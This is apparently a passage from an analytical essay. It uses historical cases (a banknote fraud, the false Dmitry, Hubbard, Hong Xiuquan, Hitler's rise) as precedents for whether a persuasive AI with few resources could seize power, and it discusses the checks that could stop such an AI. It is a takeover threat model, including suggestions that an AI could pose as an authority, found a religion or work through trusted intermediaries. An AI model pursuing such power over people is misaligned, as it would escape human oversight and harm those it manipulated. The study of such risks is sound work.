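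### The political damage

In May 1926 the army overthrew Portugal's democratic government. António Salazar became finance minister under the new regime in 1928 and was virtually dictator from 1932. The dictatorship lasted until 1974. Bloom blames the fraud for the dictatorship, but the historian Douglas Wheeler, whom Wigan quotes, thinks the scandal destabilized the government but did not bring it down.

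Wigan estimates that the extra money raised prices by 5.9 percent, which would have angered officers whose pay had already lost much of its value. His estimate assumes that prices rose in exact proportion to the money supply, and he admits the data cannot confirm it. Prices actually fell in 1925 and 1926. He gives more weight to the loss of confidence in the republic, which the scandal made look corrupt and incompetent. In January 1926, a month after the newspapers exposed Reis, officers began planning the coup that overthrew the republic.

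The scandal may have contributed to the 1926 coup, which followed it closely, but other officers had already tried two coups in 1925, before anyone knew about the notes. Wigan calls the 1926 coup unlikely without the scandal, but he also says the scandal was not a necessary condition. The safer conclusion is that it made a coup more likely. Reis gained nothing from the change of regime. In prison he fabricated documents to implicate the bank's governor, but the court did not believe them, and he eventually confessed. He was sentenced to twenty years in 1930. His fraud is a much weaker precedent than a case in which someone took over a government, because at most it helped to bring one down.

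### The first False Dmitry, 1603–1606

Dmitry, the youngest son of Tsar Ivan the Terrible, died of a throat wound in 1591, when he was eight. An official inquiry led by the nobleman Vasily Shuisky concluded that he had accidentally stabbed himself during an epileptic fit. The dynasty died out in 1598, and Boris Godunov, who was not of royal blood, became tsar. A famine between 1601 and 1603 killed a large part of the population, and many Russians saw it as punishment for having a false ruler.

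Around 1603 a young man in Poland-Lithuania announced that he was Dmitry and had escaped his killers. Godunov's government identified him as Grigory Otrepyev, a runaway monk, and most historians think he probably was. A Polish nobleman, Jerzy Mniszech, recruited troops for him in return for promises of land and marriage to Mniszech's daughter Marina. King Sigismund III gave him money and allowed the recruiting, but did not openly send an army.

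Dmitry crossed the border in October 1604 with a few thousand men. He lost a major battle in January 1605, which should have ended his campaign, but towns across southern Russia had gone over to him. Then Godunov died suddenly in April, and much of Godunov's army changed sides. Dmitry entered Moscow in June. The real Dmitry's mother, whom Godunov had forced to become a nun, publicly recognised him as her son. Shuisky had also changed his story and accepted that the boy had survived.

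The two people best able to expose the impostor had thus confirmed his claim, but their confirmation was a poor check because both stood to gain from the lie. The mother regained her position at court, and Shuisky, like many nobles, wanted the Godunovs gone.

Dmitry ruled for eleven months. His Polish guests and Catholic bride offended many people in Moscow, and Shuisky organised a conspiracy. In May 1606, nine days after the wedding, armed nobles stormed the palace. They told the crowds outside that the Poles were attacking the tsar, which suggests that many ordinary people still supported him. According to one well-known account, some palace guards refused to hand him over until someone asked the real Dmitry's mother again whether he was her son. The reply was that her son had died in 1591, and the conspirators killed the impostor. Shuisky became tsar, and within about a year another man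 was claiming to be Dmitry.

### How con stories grow

Frank Abagnale is probably the most famous impostor of the twentieth century, thanks to his 1980 memoir *Catch Me If You Can* and Steven Spielberg's film of it. He claimed that before he turned 22 he had posed as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer and had cashed $2.5 million in bad cheques. Reporters who contacted his supposed employers in 1978 could not confirm the stories. In 2020 the writer Alan Logan published records that place him in a New York prison from 1965 to 1968, during much of the time he was supposedly travelling the world. The crimes Logan could document were much smaller, such as stealing cheques from a family that had befriended him.

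The better-documented cases need some of the same caution. Voigt later said he had only wanted a passport, and a popular 1931 play spread this version, but the town hall in Köpenick did not issue passports. The account of Reis planning everything in jail comes largely from a book he wrote in prison, which Wigan calls self-congratulatory. Court records and surviving banknotes confirm what he did, but not how much he foresaw. Impostors have a reason to describe luck as planning, so an argument about what cunning alone can achieve should not rely on their word.

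### The four questions

Voigt started with the least. He had only enough money for a uniform, and he had no soldiers until he found some in the street. Reis was short of cash, but he had an office with five employees and a contact whose brother was a diplomat. The false Dmitry could read and write and was serving in a nobleman's household when he made his claim.

Voigt borrowed the army's authority and Reis the central bank's. Reis also used notaries, consulates and diplomats, and each one's involvement made the next less likely to ask questions. Dmitry borrowed the name of a dynasty, but he also needed patrons to give him troops. Of the three, only Dmitry won power over a country, and a civil war contributed much to his success.

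Dmitry could exploit the division between the Godunovs and the nobles who resented them. Reis falsely claimed that the bank's directors were quarrelling, to explain why nobody should talk to them. Voigt never had to win anyone over, so he didn't need a division to exploit.

A call to Voigt's supposed superiors would have stopped him before he reached Köpenick. Sir William could have stopped Reis by sending his own messenger to the governor. The same kind of check, made by a route the impostor does not control, could expose an AI posing as someone with authority. The Bank of Portugal could have caught Reis's fraud in May 1925 by sorting a large batch of notes by number instead of inspecting them one at a time. Dmitry was harder to stop by checking, because many of the nobles who accepted him probably never believed him.

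## Founders of new religions: L. Ron Hubbard and Hong Xiuquan

The founder of a religion builds a new institution, often on claims that are impossible to check, whereas Voigt, Reis and the false Dmitry borrowed authority from existing institutions, where someone inside could expose them. Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China, said that he was the younger brother of Jesus. He had two converts in 1843, and ten years later about half a million followers, whom he ruled from Nanjing, one of China's greatest cities. L. Ron Hubbard, an American science fiction writer, founded the Church of Scientology in 1953. It became very rich but never attracted more than a tiny minority of Americans.

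Both men started with little except words, which makes them more like an unempowered AI than the conquistadors were.

### *Dianetics* and its first readers

Hubbard wrote for pulp magazines in the 1930s and 1940s and served as a US naval officer in the Second World War. He later claimed that the war had left him blind and crippled and that he had healed himself with his own methods. The journalist Lawrence Wright examined his military records for the book *Going Clear*. In Religion News Service's *Renowned journalist throws the book at Scientology* (2013), Wright says that Hubbard's injuries and war record were largely fictional. The story was useful to Hubbard because it presented his recovery as proof that his therapy worked.

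Hubbard published his therapy, Dianetics, in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1950 and then as a book. He taught that painful experiences leave hidden memory traces, called engrams, which cause mental and physical illness. A partner called an auditor asks the patient questions until the patient relives these experiences. Hubbard claimed that a person freed from all engrams becomes "Clear", with total recall and a higher IQ. The book topped the New York Times bestseller list for 28 weeks, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Scientology Timeline*, and readers formed clubs across the United States.

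The magazine gave Hubbard an audience that already knew his name. Its editor, John W. Campbell, helped him set up a foundation and promoted Dianetics enthusiastically. Readers didn't need a licence or any training beyond the book, so they could start auditing their friends at once.

This helped Dianetics spread but gave Hubbard little control over the movement and few ways to keep charging people who already had the book. He fell out with early supporters, including Campbell. The foundation was in financial trouble within a year and went bankrupt in 1952. Meanwhile, police arrested several practitioners for practising medicine without a licence.

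### Why Hubbard turned a therapy into a church

In April 1953 Hubbard wrote to the head of the movement in Philadelphia and suggested trying the "religion angle", saying that they could hardly have a worse reputation or fewer customers. That December he incorporated the Church of Scientology in New Jersey, and its first California church opened in 1954.

The London Review of Books' *The Church of Scientology* reviews religion scholar Hugh Urban's book of the same name, which studies how Hubbard changed his descriptions of his work in response to legal threats. Regulators could test a claim to cure illness, but American courts were much less willing to judge whether a practice freed the soul. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Ballard* that a jury may not decide whether religious beliefs are true.

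The new religious label also protected Scientology's equipment. Auditors used the E-meter, a device that measures changes in the skin's electrical resistance, to look for engrams. Federal officials seized E-meters in 1963 because of the medical claims made for them. In 1971 a judge allowed the church to keep using them in religious counselling, with a warning that they had no medical value.

Urban thinks money was a powerful motive for creating the religion, but not the only one. Patients had begun to report memories of past lives, and Hubbard built a doctrine of an immortal spirit, the "thetan", around these reports. He later told auditors to dress like Christian ministers, and the church surveyed the public about the qualities they wanted in a messiah. The Los Angeles Review of Books review *Beyond Belief by Jenna Miscavige Hill* endorses Urban's description of Hubbard as a "cultural entrepreneur"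 who combined existing ideas from psychology, the occult and science fiction.

Hubbard may not have believed all of his own doctrine. In an early lecture in Philadelphia, he told his audience that he was mostly kidding them, but many followers took the doctrine more seriously than that. If a founder doesn't need to be sincere, an AI's lack of religious belief would not by itself prevent it from founding a religion.

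### From first course to billion-year contract

New members began with inexpensive books and introductory courses, then paid for auditing. They got hours of close attention, a group of friends and a clear measure of progress. From 1966, Hubbard introduced secret levels above "Clear", called "Operating Thetan". The church promised they would bring spiritual freedom and eventually powers such as telepathy. Its chart lists fifteen of these levels, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project says Hubbard seems to have finished only eight before he died. Reaching the advanced levels could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

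Because the levels were secret, members could not judge what they were buying until they had paid for it. By then they had also spent years on the courses and made most of their friends in the church. The film director Paul Haggis reached the level that blames human suffering on the crimes of a galactic dictator 75 million years ago. LAist's *Hollywood hot shots Scientology and a story worth the risk* reports that he thought the story was "madness" but stayed for years.

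The most committed members joined the Sea Organization, which Hubbard created in the late 1960s to crew his ships. It later ran the church on land. Its members wore naval uniforms and signed billion-year contracts to cover future lives. The Village Voice's *Scientology in The New Yorker* reports pay of about $50 a week for very long hours. Wright describes re-education camps for those who offended the leadership. The church also told members to cut off relatives it considered hostile, so someone who left could lose a job, a home and a family at once. The church compares the Sea Organization to a monastic order and defends these separations as sometimes necessary for spiritual growth.

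Hubbard didn't have to persuade each recruit himself, because auditors did the counselling and local organizers ran branches much like business franchises. By 1959 he could afford a country house in England as his headquarters. He left it in 1967, lived mostly at sea until 1975 and spent his last years in hiding, while subordinates ran the organization. After he died in 1986, one of those subordinates, David Miscavige, took control.

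### Operation Snow White and the tax exemption

The US Internal Revenue Service withdrew the tax exemption of Scientology's Washington church in 1958 and its California church's in 1967. It had concluded that most of the income was benefiting Hubbard's family. In 1973 the church's intelligence branch, the Guardian's Office, began Operation Snow White, a campaign to find and remove unfavourable records about Scientology and Hubbard. Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue, supervised the office.

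One member got a job as an IRS clerk. He and others entered offices, copied files and planted a listening device in a room where officials were going to discuss Scientology. The London Review of Books reports that they obtained 30,000 pages from the IRS. Worldwide, the operation targeted 136 government agencies, embassies and private organizations.

In June 1976 FBI agents confronted two of the infiltrators in a Washington courthouse. One of them surrendered a year later and described the operation. In July 1977 the FBI sent 134 agents into Scientology offices in Washington and Los Angeles. They found plans to have Paulette Cooper, a journalist who had criticized Scientology, jailed or committed to a mental hospital. A grand jury indicted eleven members in 1978, and courts convicted all of them, including Mary Sue Hubbard, in 1979 and 1980. Prosecutors named L. Ron Hubbard as a co-conspirator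 but did not charge him.

The operation shows that a group with no official power can put people inside a government by having them apply for ordinary jobs. The church gained information about the IRS but no control over the agency, and the tax dispute continued for another sixteen years.

The church won that dispute mainly through open pressure. The church and its members filed more than 2,200 lawsuits against the IRS. In 1991 Miscavige and a colleague visited the head of the agency without an appointment and offered to drop all the suits in exchange for a tax exemption. In 1993 the IRS exempted every Scientology organization in the country, including a publisher of Hubbard's fiction, and the church paid $12.5 million.

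This was granted authority because the IRS was entitled to give the exemption, but the church had made it expensive for the IRS to keep refusing. Any organization with enough money and patience could try the same approach without hiding its identity or breaking the law.

### Claimed and estimated membership

In *Scientology revealed*, Warwick quotes Wright's report that the church claims 12 million members. Balmer, reviewing the same book, mentions a claim of 4.4 million new members a year. At that rate the church would recruit 12 million people in less than three years.

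The American Religious Identification Survey estimated that the United States had 55,000 Scientologists in 2001 and 25,000 in 2008. A church official claimed 3.5 million American members in 2007, 140 times the survey's 2008 estimate. The survey's estimates are imprecise because they are based on very few Scientologists. It interviewed roughly 50,000 adults each time, so each represented about 4,000 people, which implies that it found only about thirteen Scientologists in 2001 and six in 2008. The apparent fall could be partly chance, but if the official's figure had been right, the 2008 survey should have found more than 800.

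American law protected Scientology from the state, but it also let customers leave and rivals compete. The high prices that made the church rich limited how many people could advance, and its secret teachings lost much of their value after former members put them on the internet in the 1990s. Legal protection was weaker in some other countries, and a French court convicted the church of fraud in 2009. Hubbard's case shows that a skilled persuader can get rich without gaining power over many people, though others have gained far more power, as Hitler did in Germany.

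### Hong's examinations and visions

Hong was born in 1814 into a Hakka farming family near Canton. The Hakka were a Chinese minority with their own dialect, and their neighbours often treated them as intruders. Hong was a gifted student, and his relatives pooled their money so he could prepare for the civil service examinations, which tested knowledge of the Confucian classics and led to government office. He failed them in 1827, 1836, 1837 and 1843.

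After the third failure, Hong collapsed and had visions on and off for forty days. An old man with a golden beard gave him a sword for killing demons, and a middle-aged man whom he called his elder brother helped him fight them. In 1843 he read a Christian tract he had picked up in Canton years earlier. He decided that the old man was God, the elder brother was Jesus, and he himself was God's second son.

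Most of what historians know about these years comes from Hong's cousin, Hong Rengan, who told the story to Theodore Hamberg, a Swedish missionary in Hong Kong. Stephen Platt's *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom* (2012) calls Hamberg's published version propaganda, because it aimed to win foreign support for the rebels. Its claim that Hong foresaw the fighting that later brought him recruits therefore deserves little trust.

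### How Feng Yunshan built the God Worshippers

Hong's first converts were Hong Rengan and a neighbour, Feng Yunshan. They then baptized members of their own families. All three men were schoolteachers, and they lost pupils after removing the tablets honouring Confucius from their classrooms. In 1844 Hong Xiuquan and Feng set out to preach in other villages.

Hong soon went home, but Feng stayed in the hills of neighbouring Guangxi province and organized congregations, mostly of poor Hakka, called the Society of God Worshippers. Members accepted Hong as their spiritual leader, although many had never met him. Hong spent part of 1847 studying in Canton with Issachar Roberts, an American missionary, who put off baptizing him. A Victorian article in Dickens Journals Online says Hong then set off for Guangxi with a few coins, which robbers took. At Thistle Mountain he found that Feng had gathered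 2,000 converts.

This may be the part of the story most relevant to an AI, because Hong gained most of his early followers without being present. But Feng spent years living among the villagers, and they probably trusted Hong because they trusted Feng.

In 1848 officials arrested Feng, and Hong left to seek his release. While both were away, a charcoal burner named Yang Xiuqing went into trances and spoke as God the Father. Another poor villager, Xiao Chaogui, spoke as Jesus. Other believers had trances too. Hong ruled that some of their messages came from the devil, but he accepted Yang's and Xiao's. Accepting them helped hold the congregations together, but it also let Yang give Hong orders in God's name.

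### From a local feud to an army

An epidemic struck Guangxi in 1850, and many people joined Hong's movement because they heard that praying to his God could cure the sick. Platt doubts that the epidemic would have been enough to produce an army, and thinks the decisive event was a war that autumn between the Hakka and longer-settled villagers, who had competed for land and water for years. When the settled villagers burned Hakka homes, the Hakka turned to the God Worshippers for protection. Local officials sided against the Hakka and sent soldiers to arrest Hong and Feng, but armed believers drove the soldiers off.

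By then the leaders had told members to sell their property and put the money in a common treasury, which fed everyone. This gave refugees food and safety but left them with nothing to return to. The men also let their hair grow, although the dynasty required Chinese men, on pain of death, to shave the front of the head and wear a braid. The government later executed relatives of known rebels, so leaving the movement could be as dangerous as staying.

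Hong's strict rules also drove potential allies away. Dickens Journals Online describes how eight chiefs of the Triads, a secret society opposed to the dynasty, joined him with their troops. When Hong beheaded one of his preachers for offences that included keeping money that belonged to the common fund, seven of the chiefs left, and some fought for the emperor. Hong lost soldiers, but those who stayed had accepted his discipline.

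On 11 January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, or Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace.

| Date | Followers | What brought them in |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2 | family and friendship |
| 1847 | about 2,000 | Feng's preaching |
| end of 1850 | tens of thousands | the epidemic and the Hakka war |
| January 1853 | about 500,000 | the march north, hatred of the dynasty, conscription |

The last figure is rough and probably includes families. If about 20,000 people had gathered by the end of 1850, the movement grew 25-fold in two years, despite heavy losses. According to ChinaFile's *River of Fire*, a river ambush in 1852 killed 10,000 of Hong's soldiers, many of them early believers. Feng was mortally wounded at about the same time. The army failed to take two provincial capitals, then captured a third, Wuchang, in January 1853, along with a million ounces of silver. It sailed down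 the Yangtze, took Nanjing on 19 March and massacred the city's Manchu population.

The Manchus, a people from north of the Great Wall, had ruled China as the Qing dynasty since 1644. By 1850 their government had lost a war with Britain and had a new, inexperienced emperor. Hong called the Manchus demons who had stolen China. Platt argues that this ethnic appeal must explain much of the movement's later growth, because religious conversion and conscription could hardly have produced such large armies. *God's Chinese Son*, by the historian Jonathan Spence and reviewed in *River of Fire*, concentrates instead on Hong's visions and his reading of the Bible. Spence's approach explains the first 2,000 followers well, but Platt's better fits the next half million, since an army on the march had little time to teach recruits a new religion.

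Hardship alone would not have been enough either. In *God's Chinese Son*, a review of the same book, Shalizi notes that, according to historians of such movements, misery and oppression alone do not make people join. China had many millions of poor farmers, but the first mass recruits came from a community that had just lost its homes and already had a group to turn to.

### Yang Xiuqing and the split of 1856

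After the capture of Nanjing, Hong withdrew into a palace, and Yang, a capable organizer, ran the army and the government. Yang also kept going into trances and speaking as God. In one of these trances, in December 1853, he ordered that Hong be flogged for mistreating women in the palace. Hong lay down to accept the punishment, and Yang, still speaking as God, forgave him.

In 1856 Yang reportedly demanded an imperial title equal to Hong's. On 2 September another leader, Wei Changhui, killed Yang, probably on Hong's orders. Wei's men then killed thousands of Yang's followers and the family of Shi Dakai, one of the best Taiping generals. Hong had Wei executed that autumn. The next year Shi left Nanjing with a large army and never came back.

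Hong based his authority on private revelation, so he could not easily deny the same authority to others who convincingly claimed revelations of their own. Hubbard guarded against this by insisting that he alone could produce doctrine, and after his death the church's lawyers enforced its copyrights. This made Scientology easier to control than the Taiping movement but limited how much a talented subordinate could add.

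### The fall of Nanjing

The Taiping sent an army towards Beijing in 1853, but it was too small to take the capital, and imperial forces destroyed it by 1855. The Taiping attack on Confucianism also turned much of the educated elite against the rebels. The scholar-official Zeng Guofan raised a new army in his home province of Hunan, and it became more effective than the dynasty's regular troops. In 1861 it took Anqing, the city that protected Nanjing against attack from upriver.

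Some foreigners had hoped for a Christian government in China. Roberts came to Nanjing in 1860 to advise his former student, but fled in January 1862 and denounced the movement. Britain and France had fought a war against the dynasty until 1860, but in 1862 they joined the campaign against the rebels near Shanghai. *Civilization and Barbarism*, Duffy's review of Platt's book, explains that the American Civil War had hurt Britain's economy and that the British government thought the Taiping would be a bad trading partner.

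Platt expected to find that this intervention had made little difference, but he concluded that it was indispensable because the two Chinese sides were so evenly matched. If he is right, the American Civil War contributed to the fall of Hong's state.

Hong died on 1 June 1864, and Zeng's troops took Nanjing on 19 July. Platt estimates that at least 20 million people died in the war, many from famine and disease. Times Higher Education's *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom* (2012) gives a figure of 20 million to 80 million.

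### Why one founder won a state and the other a business

Hubbard started with a talent for writing quickly, a magazine that would print his work and some fame among its readers. Hong had an education, a large clan and a modest teaching job. Neither had soldiers or much money, so both cases support premise 1, that weak people have gained great power. Hubbard's power, however, was mostly over his own followers.

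Hubbard used the prestige of science and then the legal protections of religion. Hong claimed the authority of the Christian God, whom few of his listeners knew much about, and at first he relied on the trust that Feng had earned. An AI could produce doctrine as easily as either of them, and some people have already formed followings around chatbots, but it might still need someone like Feng whom potential followers already trust.

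The difference in scale came more from the conflicts around the two men than from their skill. Hong's movement offered to defend its recruits against enemies who were burning their houses. Hubbard's customers were unhappy or curious people in a rich and peaceful country. They distrusted psychiatrists, as he did, but few would have fought a war over it.

The Qing government had its best chance to stop Hong before the end of 1850. Officials detained Feng in 1848 but released him, and they later sent too few soldiers to arrest the leaders. They could also have protected the Hakka, who might then have had no reason to join an army. American prosecutors stopped Operation Snow White and jailed people near the top of Scientology, but the church kept its money, its staff and its right to operate. Closing it would have meant giving the government power to decide which religions were genuine, and the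 law was designed to make that difficult.

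## Hitler's rise from a tiny party to the chancellorship

Hong gained an army after a local war had driven villagers from their homes. Adolf Hitler took power in an industrial country with elections, courts and a professional army, and many people attribute this to his speeches. If they are right, his career is strong evidence that a persuasive enough AI would need little else to take power.

### The argument over the best possible persuader

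The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that an AI could recruit followers better than the best cult leaders in history. Nostalgebraist thought an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, but probably not a "super-Hubbard" who could attract people who would normally never join a cult. On this view, the audience may limit recruitment, since some people might not join no matter who is speaking.

Scott Alexander replied that anyone who treats the most extreme case so far as the limit should have to give evidence for it. He gave the example of Socrates, who might have concluded from Athenian winters that nothing could get colder than about 40°F. Scientists later found the true minimum by experiment and theory, but Alexander had seen no comparable evidence of a maximum for persuasion. He added that Hubbard might be the limit only for people we still call cult leaders. He ranked Hitler, who went from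 nothing to dictator in about ten years, above Hubbard, and Muhammad above Hitler, while making clear that he was not calling Muhammad evil or manipulative. He wrote that the level to worry about was the one above Muhammad.

Alexander made a more careful argument in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argued that a few people are far more charismatic than everyone else, whereas a natural limit near their level would leave many people bunched just below it. This suggests that the highest charisma reached so far depends on how many humans there have been. He only weakly predicted superhuman persuasion.

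In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Clark (2026) reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* that the advantage came from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length.

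So it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans, at least in a conversation about policy or charity. But joining a movement is a much bigger commitment than changing an opinion or giving some money, so nostalgebraist could still be right about the super-Hubbard.

Alexander's ladder ranks people by the power they ended up with, which reflects their persuasive skill only if they gained that power through persuasion.

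### From army lecturer to party leader

Hitler was born in Austria in 1889, the son of a customs official. He fought in the German army in the First World War and stayed in the army afterwards. In 1919 Captain Karl Mayr, who ran an army propaganda office in Munich, sent him on a political course and then had him lecture soldiers against communism. On 12 September Mayr sent him to observe a meeting of the German Workers' Party, a small nationalist group. Hitler argued so forcefully with a visitor that Anton Drexler, one of the party's founders, urged him to come back.

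He joined soon afterwards as roughly the 55th member. His membership number was 555 because the party started counting at 501 to look bigger. Alexander says early Nazi leaders were amazed by the new recruit, and this part of his account fits the record. Drexler reportedly told a colleague that the man had a big mouth and they could use him.

In February 1920 Hitler spoke to about 2,000 people in a Munich beer hall. The army went on paying him until the end of March, and in December, army money helped the party buy a newspaper. In July 1921 he resigned in a quarrel over a merger with another group. The other leaders gave him almost complete control to get him back, because nobody else could fill the halls.

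By November 1923 the Nazi Party had about 55,000 members, a thousand times as many as when Hitler joined. Hyperinflation and the French occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, had made many Germans desperate that year, but other nationalist groups in Munich had the same opportunity and grew less. The party's growth in this period is the best evidence that Hitler's speaking mattered.

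### The failed coup and the speaking bans

On 8 November 1923 Hitler and his armed followers stormed a beer hall where Bavaria's leaders were meeting. He forced them at gunpoint to support a march on Berlin, but they withdrew their support as soon as they were out of his sight. The next day he and Erich Ludendorff, a famous general, led about 2,000 men into the centre of Munich. The police opened fire, killing more than a dozen marchers, and the coup collapsed.

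The judges at Hitler's trial sympathized with him. They let him make long political speeches, gave him the minimum sentence of five years and refused to deport him, although he was an Austrian citizen. He was free by the end of 1924.

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) describes how Hitler changed his strategy. While in detention, he told the fundraiser Kurt Lüdecke that the party would have to hold its nose and enter parliament. He said that outvoting its opponents might take longer than shooting them, but that their own constitution would guarantee the result. After his release he promised to obey the law, and the authorities lifted their ban on the party.

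His first big speech, in February 1925, was so inflammatory that Bavaria banned him from speaking in public. Prussia, Saxony and several other states imposed similar bans. Attendance at party meetings fell and the party did badly in state elections, so officials concluded that it was no longer dangerous. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927.

The speaking bans don't clearly show that the party depended on Hitler's speeches, because the German economy was also recovering in these years, which hurt every radical party. The party won 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928, when Hitler had been free to speak in Bavaria for more than a year but was still banned in Prussia.

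| Parliamentary election | Nazi share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 |

Between the first and third of these elections, the Great Depression raised registered unemployment from about 1.4 million to more than five million. Hitler also gave speeches constantly in this period, so the national figures alone are not enough to separate his influence from that of the slump.

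### Whether Hitler's speeches won votes

Selb and Munzert tried to separate the two by comparing places. They recorded 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, or about 10,000 per appearance. That total counts people again each time they attended. The Nazis received about 13.7 million votes in July 1932, so most of their voters had probably never heard Hitler in person.

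Hitler's party chose where he spoke, and it might have sent him to places where it was already gaining support. A simple comparison of places he visited with places he didn't would then make his speeches seem to have caused gains that were coming anyway. To address this, Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely he was to visit each area from factors such as the number of voters, the strength of the local party, the activities of other Nazi speakers and, from 1932, the distance to an airfield. They then matched areas he visited with similar areas he didn't, and compared how much the Nazi vote had changed in each since the previous election.

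If the vote rose by 20 points in the visited areas and 19 in the matched ones, for example, the estimated effect of the visit would be one point. The comparison group excluded neighbouring areas because people there might have travelled to the speech or heard about it from friends.

They found that the speeches made almost no difference in the parliamentary elections but helped Hitler in the second round of the 1932 presidential election. That campaign lasted only about a week, and Hitler flew from city to city and dominated it. He still lost to the sitting president, Paul von Hindenburg, 36.8 percent to 53 percent.

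Selb and Munzert cite a study by Maja Adena and her colleagues (2015) that compared support for the Nazis with estimates of how well each area could receive radio broadcasts. Before 1933, when the government kept the Nazis off the air, areas with better reception gave them less support. Soon after the party took over the radio, the relationship reversed. In those few months, Hitler had gained control of the broadcasters but had not become a better speaker.

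### How clubs helped the party grow

The party also recruited through people who already knew one another. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) counted the clubs and associations listed in the directories of 229 German towns and cities, including choirs, bowling clubs, and groups for animal breeders and veterans. It compared the number of clubs per resident with how quickly local people joined the Nazi Party.

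People joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs. Where club density was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between towns, entry into the party was at least 15 percent faster. This held for ordinary social clubs as well as military ones. The Nazis also later won more votes in towns where more people had joined early.

The clubs seem to have helped Nazism spread quickly once politics had already started to fail, but they did not cause it. In states with more stable governments, such as Prussia, the three economists found no clear link between clubs and party membership. The dense social network also meant that most recruits could hear the case for joining from a neighbour or a fellow singer, much as Hong's converts heard it from Feng.

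A press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, says Hitler's charisma as a speaker mattered less than the conditions around him, including weak state institutions and voters' alienation from the established parties. This comes close to saying that his talent hardly mattered, which does not necessarily follow from the two studies.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Selb and Munzert's data begin in 1927, when Hitler had already led the party for almost six years, so they don't cover the 55,000 people who joined before the coup. Their method also compares counties he visited with counties he didn't, so it cannot detect an effect that was the same in both. If newspaper reports of his speeches had raised the Nazi vote by five points in every county, the method would have missed the increase.

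Election results also don't measure Hitler's hold over other leaders in his party. In February 1926 he met at Bamberg with northern organizers who wanted a more socialist programme. Joseph Goebbels, who was one of them, left in despair at Hitler's speech. Hitler then invited him to Munich and flattered him, and by April Goebbels wrote in his diary that he loved Hitler. He later ran the party's propaganda. Winning over a few dozen such people may have helped Hitler more than several percentage points of the vote, because it helped hold his party together while rival nationalist parties kept splitting.

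### How the conservatives gave him the chancellorship

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. The German president appointed the chancellor, and since 1930 chancellors had governed mainly through the president's emergency decrees because parliament was deadlocked. Hitler therefore needed President Hindenburg to appoint him. Hindenburg, who was 84 when he won re-election in 1932, disliked Hitler.

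Hitler needed German citizenship to stand against Hindenburg for president. He had given up his Austrian citizenship in 1925 and was stateless. In February 1932 a Nazi minister in the small state of Brunswick appointed him to a minor government post, which automatically made him a German citizen.

After the July election Hitler demanded the chancellorship. Hindenburg offered him a place in the government under Franz von Papen, the conservative chancellor, but Hitler refused. In November the Nazis lost two million votes. The party was short of money, and in December Gregor Strasser, who ran its organization, resigned because he thought Hitler should have accepted a lesser post. Many observers thought the movement had peaked.

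Papen rescued Hitler because he wanted revenge on General Kurt von Schleicher, who had replaced him as chancellor. On 4 January 1933 Papen and Hitler met at a banker's house in Cologne to discuss a joint government. Papen then helped to persuade Hindenburg to appoint Hitler, with support from the president's son and other conservatives. They wanted Nazi votes behind an authoritarian government and believed they could control Hitler. On 30 January Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen, who became vice-chancellor, told a sceptical friend that the conservatives had hired Hitler.

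Hindenburg granted Hitler the chancellorship, as he was entitled to do. Hitler's followers could not have forced Hindenburg to appoint him, since the army would almost certainly have defeated them. Hitler had persuaded a third of the electorate to vote for him, and Papen would not have dealt with him otherwise. But that support was already shrinking when Papen came to see him, and it had not been enough to make him chancellor in August.

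But the two Nazi ministers held useful posts. Wilhelm Frick became interior minister. Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police, the largest force in the country, and enrolled stormtroopers as auxiliary officers. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the parliament building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, press and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. The police arrested thousands of communists.

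Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent on 5 March. Hitler then asked parliament to pass an Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that broke the constitution. The Act needed a two-thirds majority, and on 23 March it passed by 444 votes to 94, with stormtroopers in the building. The police had kept all 81 communist deputies away, and some Social Democrats were in prison or in hiding. But 444 votes was more than two thirds of all 647 seats, so the Act would have passed even if every missing deputy had come and voted no. The Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties voted for it, partly out of fear and partly because Hitler had promised to respect the churches.

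Hitler won a continent with the German army, which he commanded because he was head of the German state. The *Superintelligence FAQ* skips this step, the most important one, when it credits the conquest to his oratory.

### What Hitler's own skill explains

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post that uses Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon as precedents for AI, discusses an objection from the author's friend that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". The friend argues that when someone finds a new way to gain power, other people notice and adapt, so nobody keeps an advantage for long. The post replies that these men overcame such resistance, and that Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years before they succeeded, which would be odd if they had only been lucky.

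Hitler's plans are weaker evidence than this suggests. He planned a coup, which failed, and then planned to outvote his opponents, which he never managed. He got into office by a third route, which depended on Papen's quarrel with Schleicher.

Strasser and others wanted to accept junior posts while the party was still strong, but Hitler held out for the chancellorship as the party's money ran out. This was a gamble, and if Papen had not come to him in January 1933, historians might now cite it as the mistake that ended his career. But he seems to have understood better than almost anyone around him, including Papen, how much power the office would give someone willing to misuse it.

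### Muhammad and Stalin

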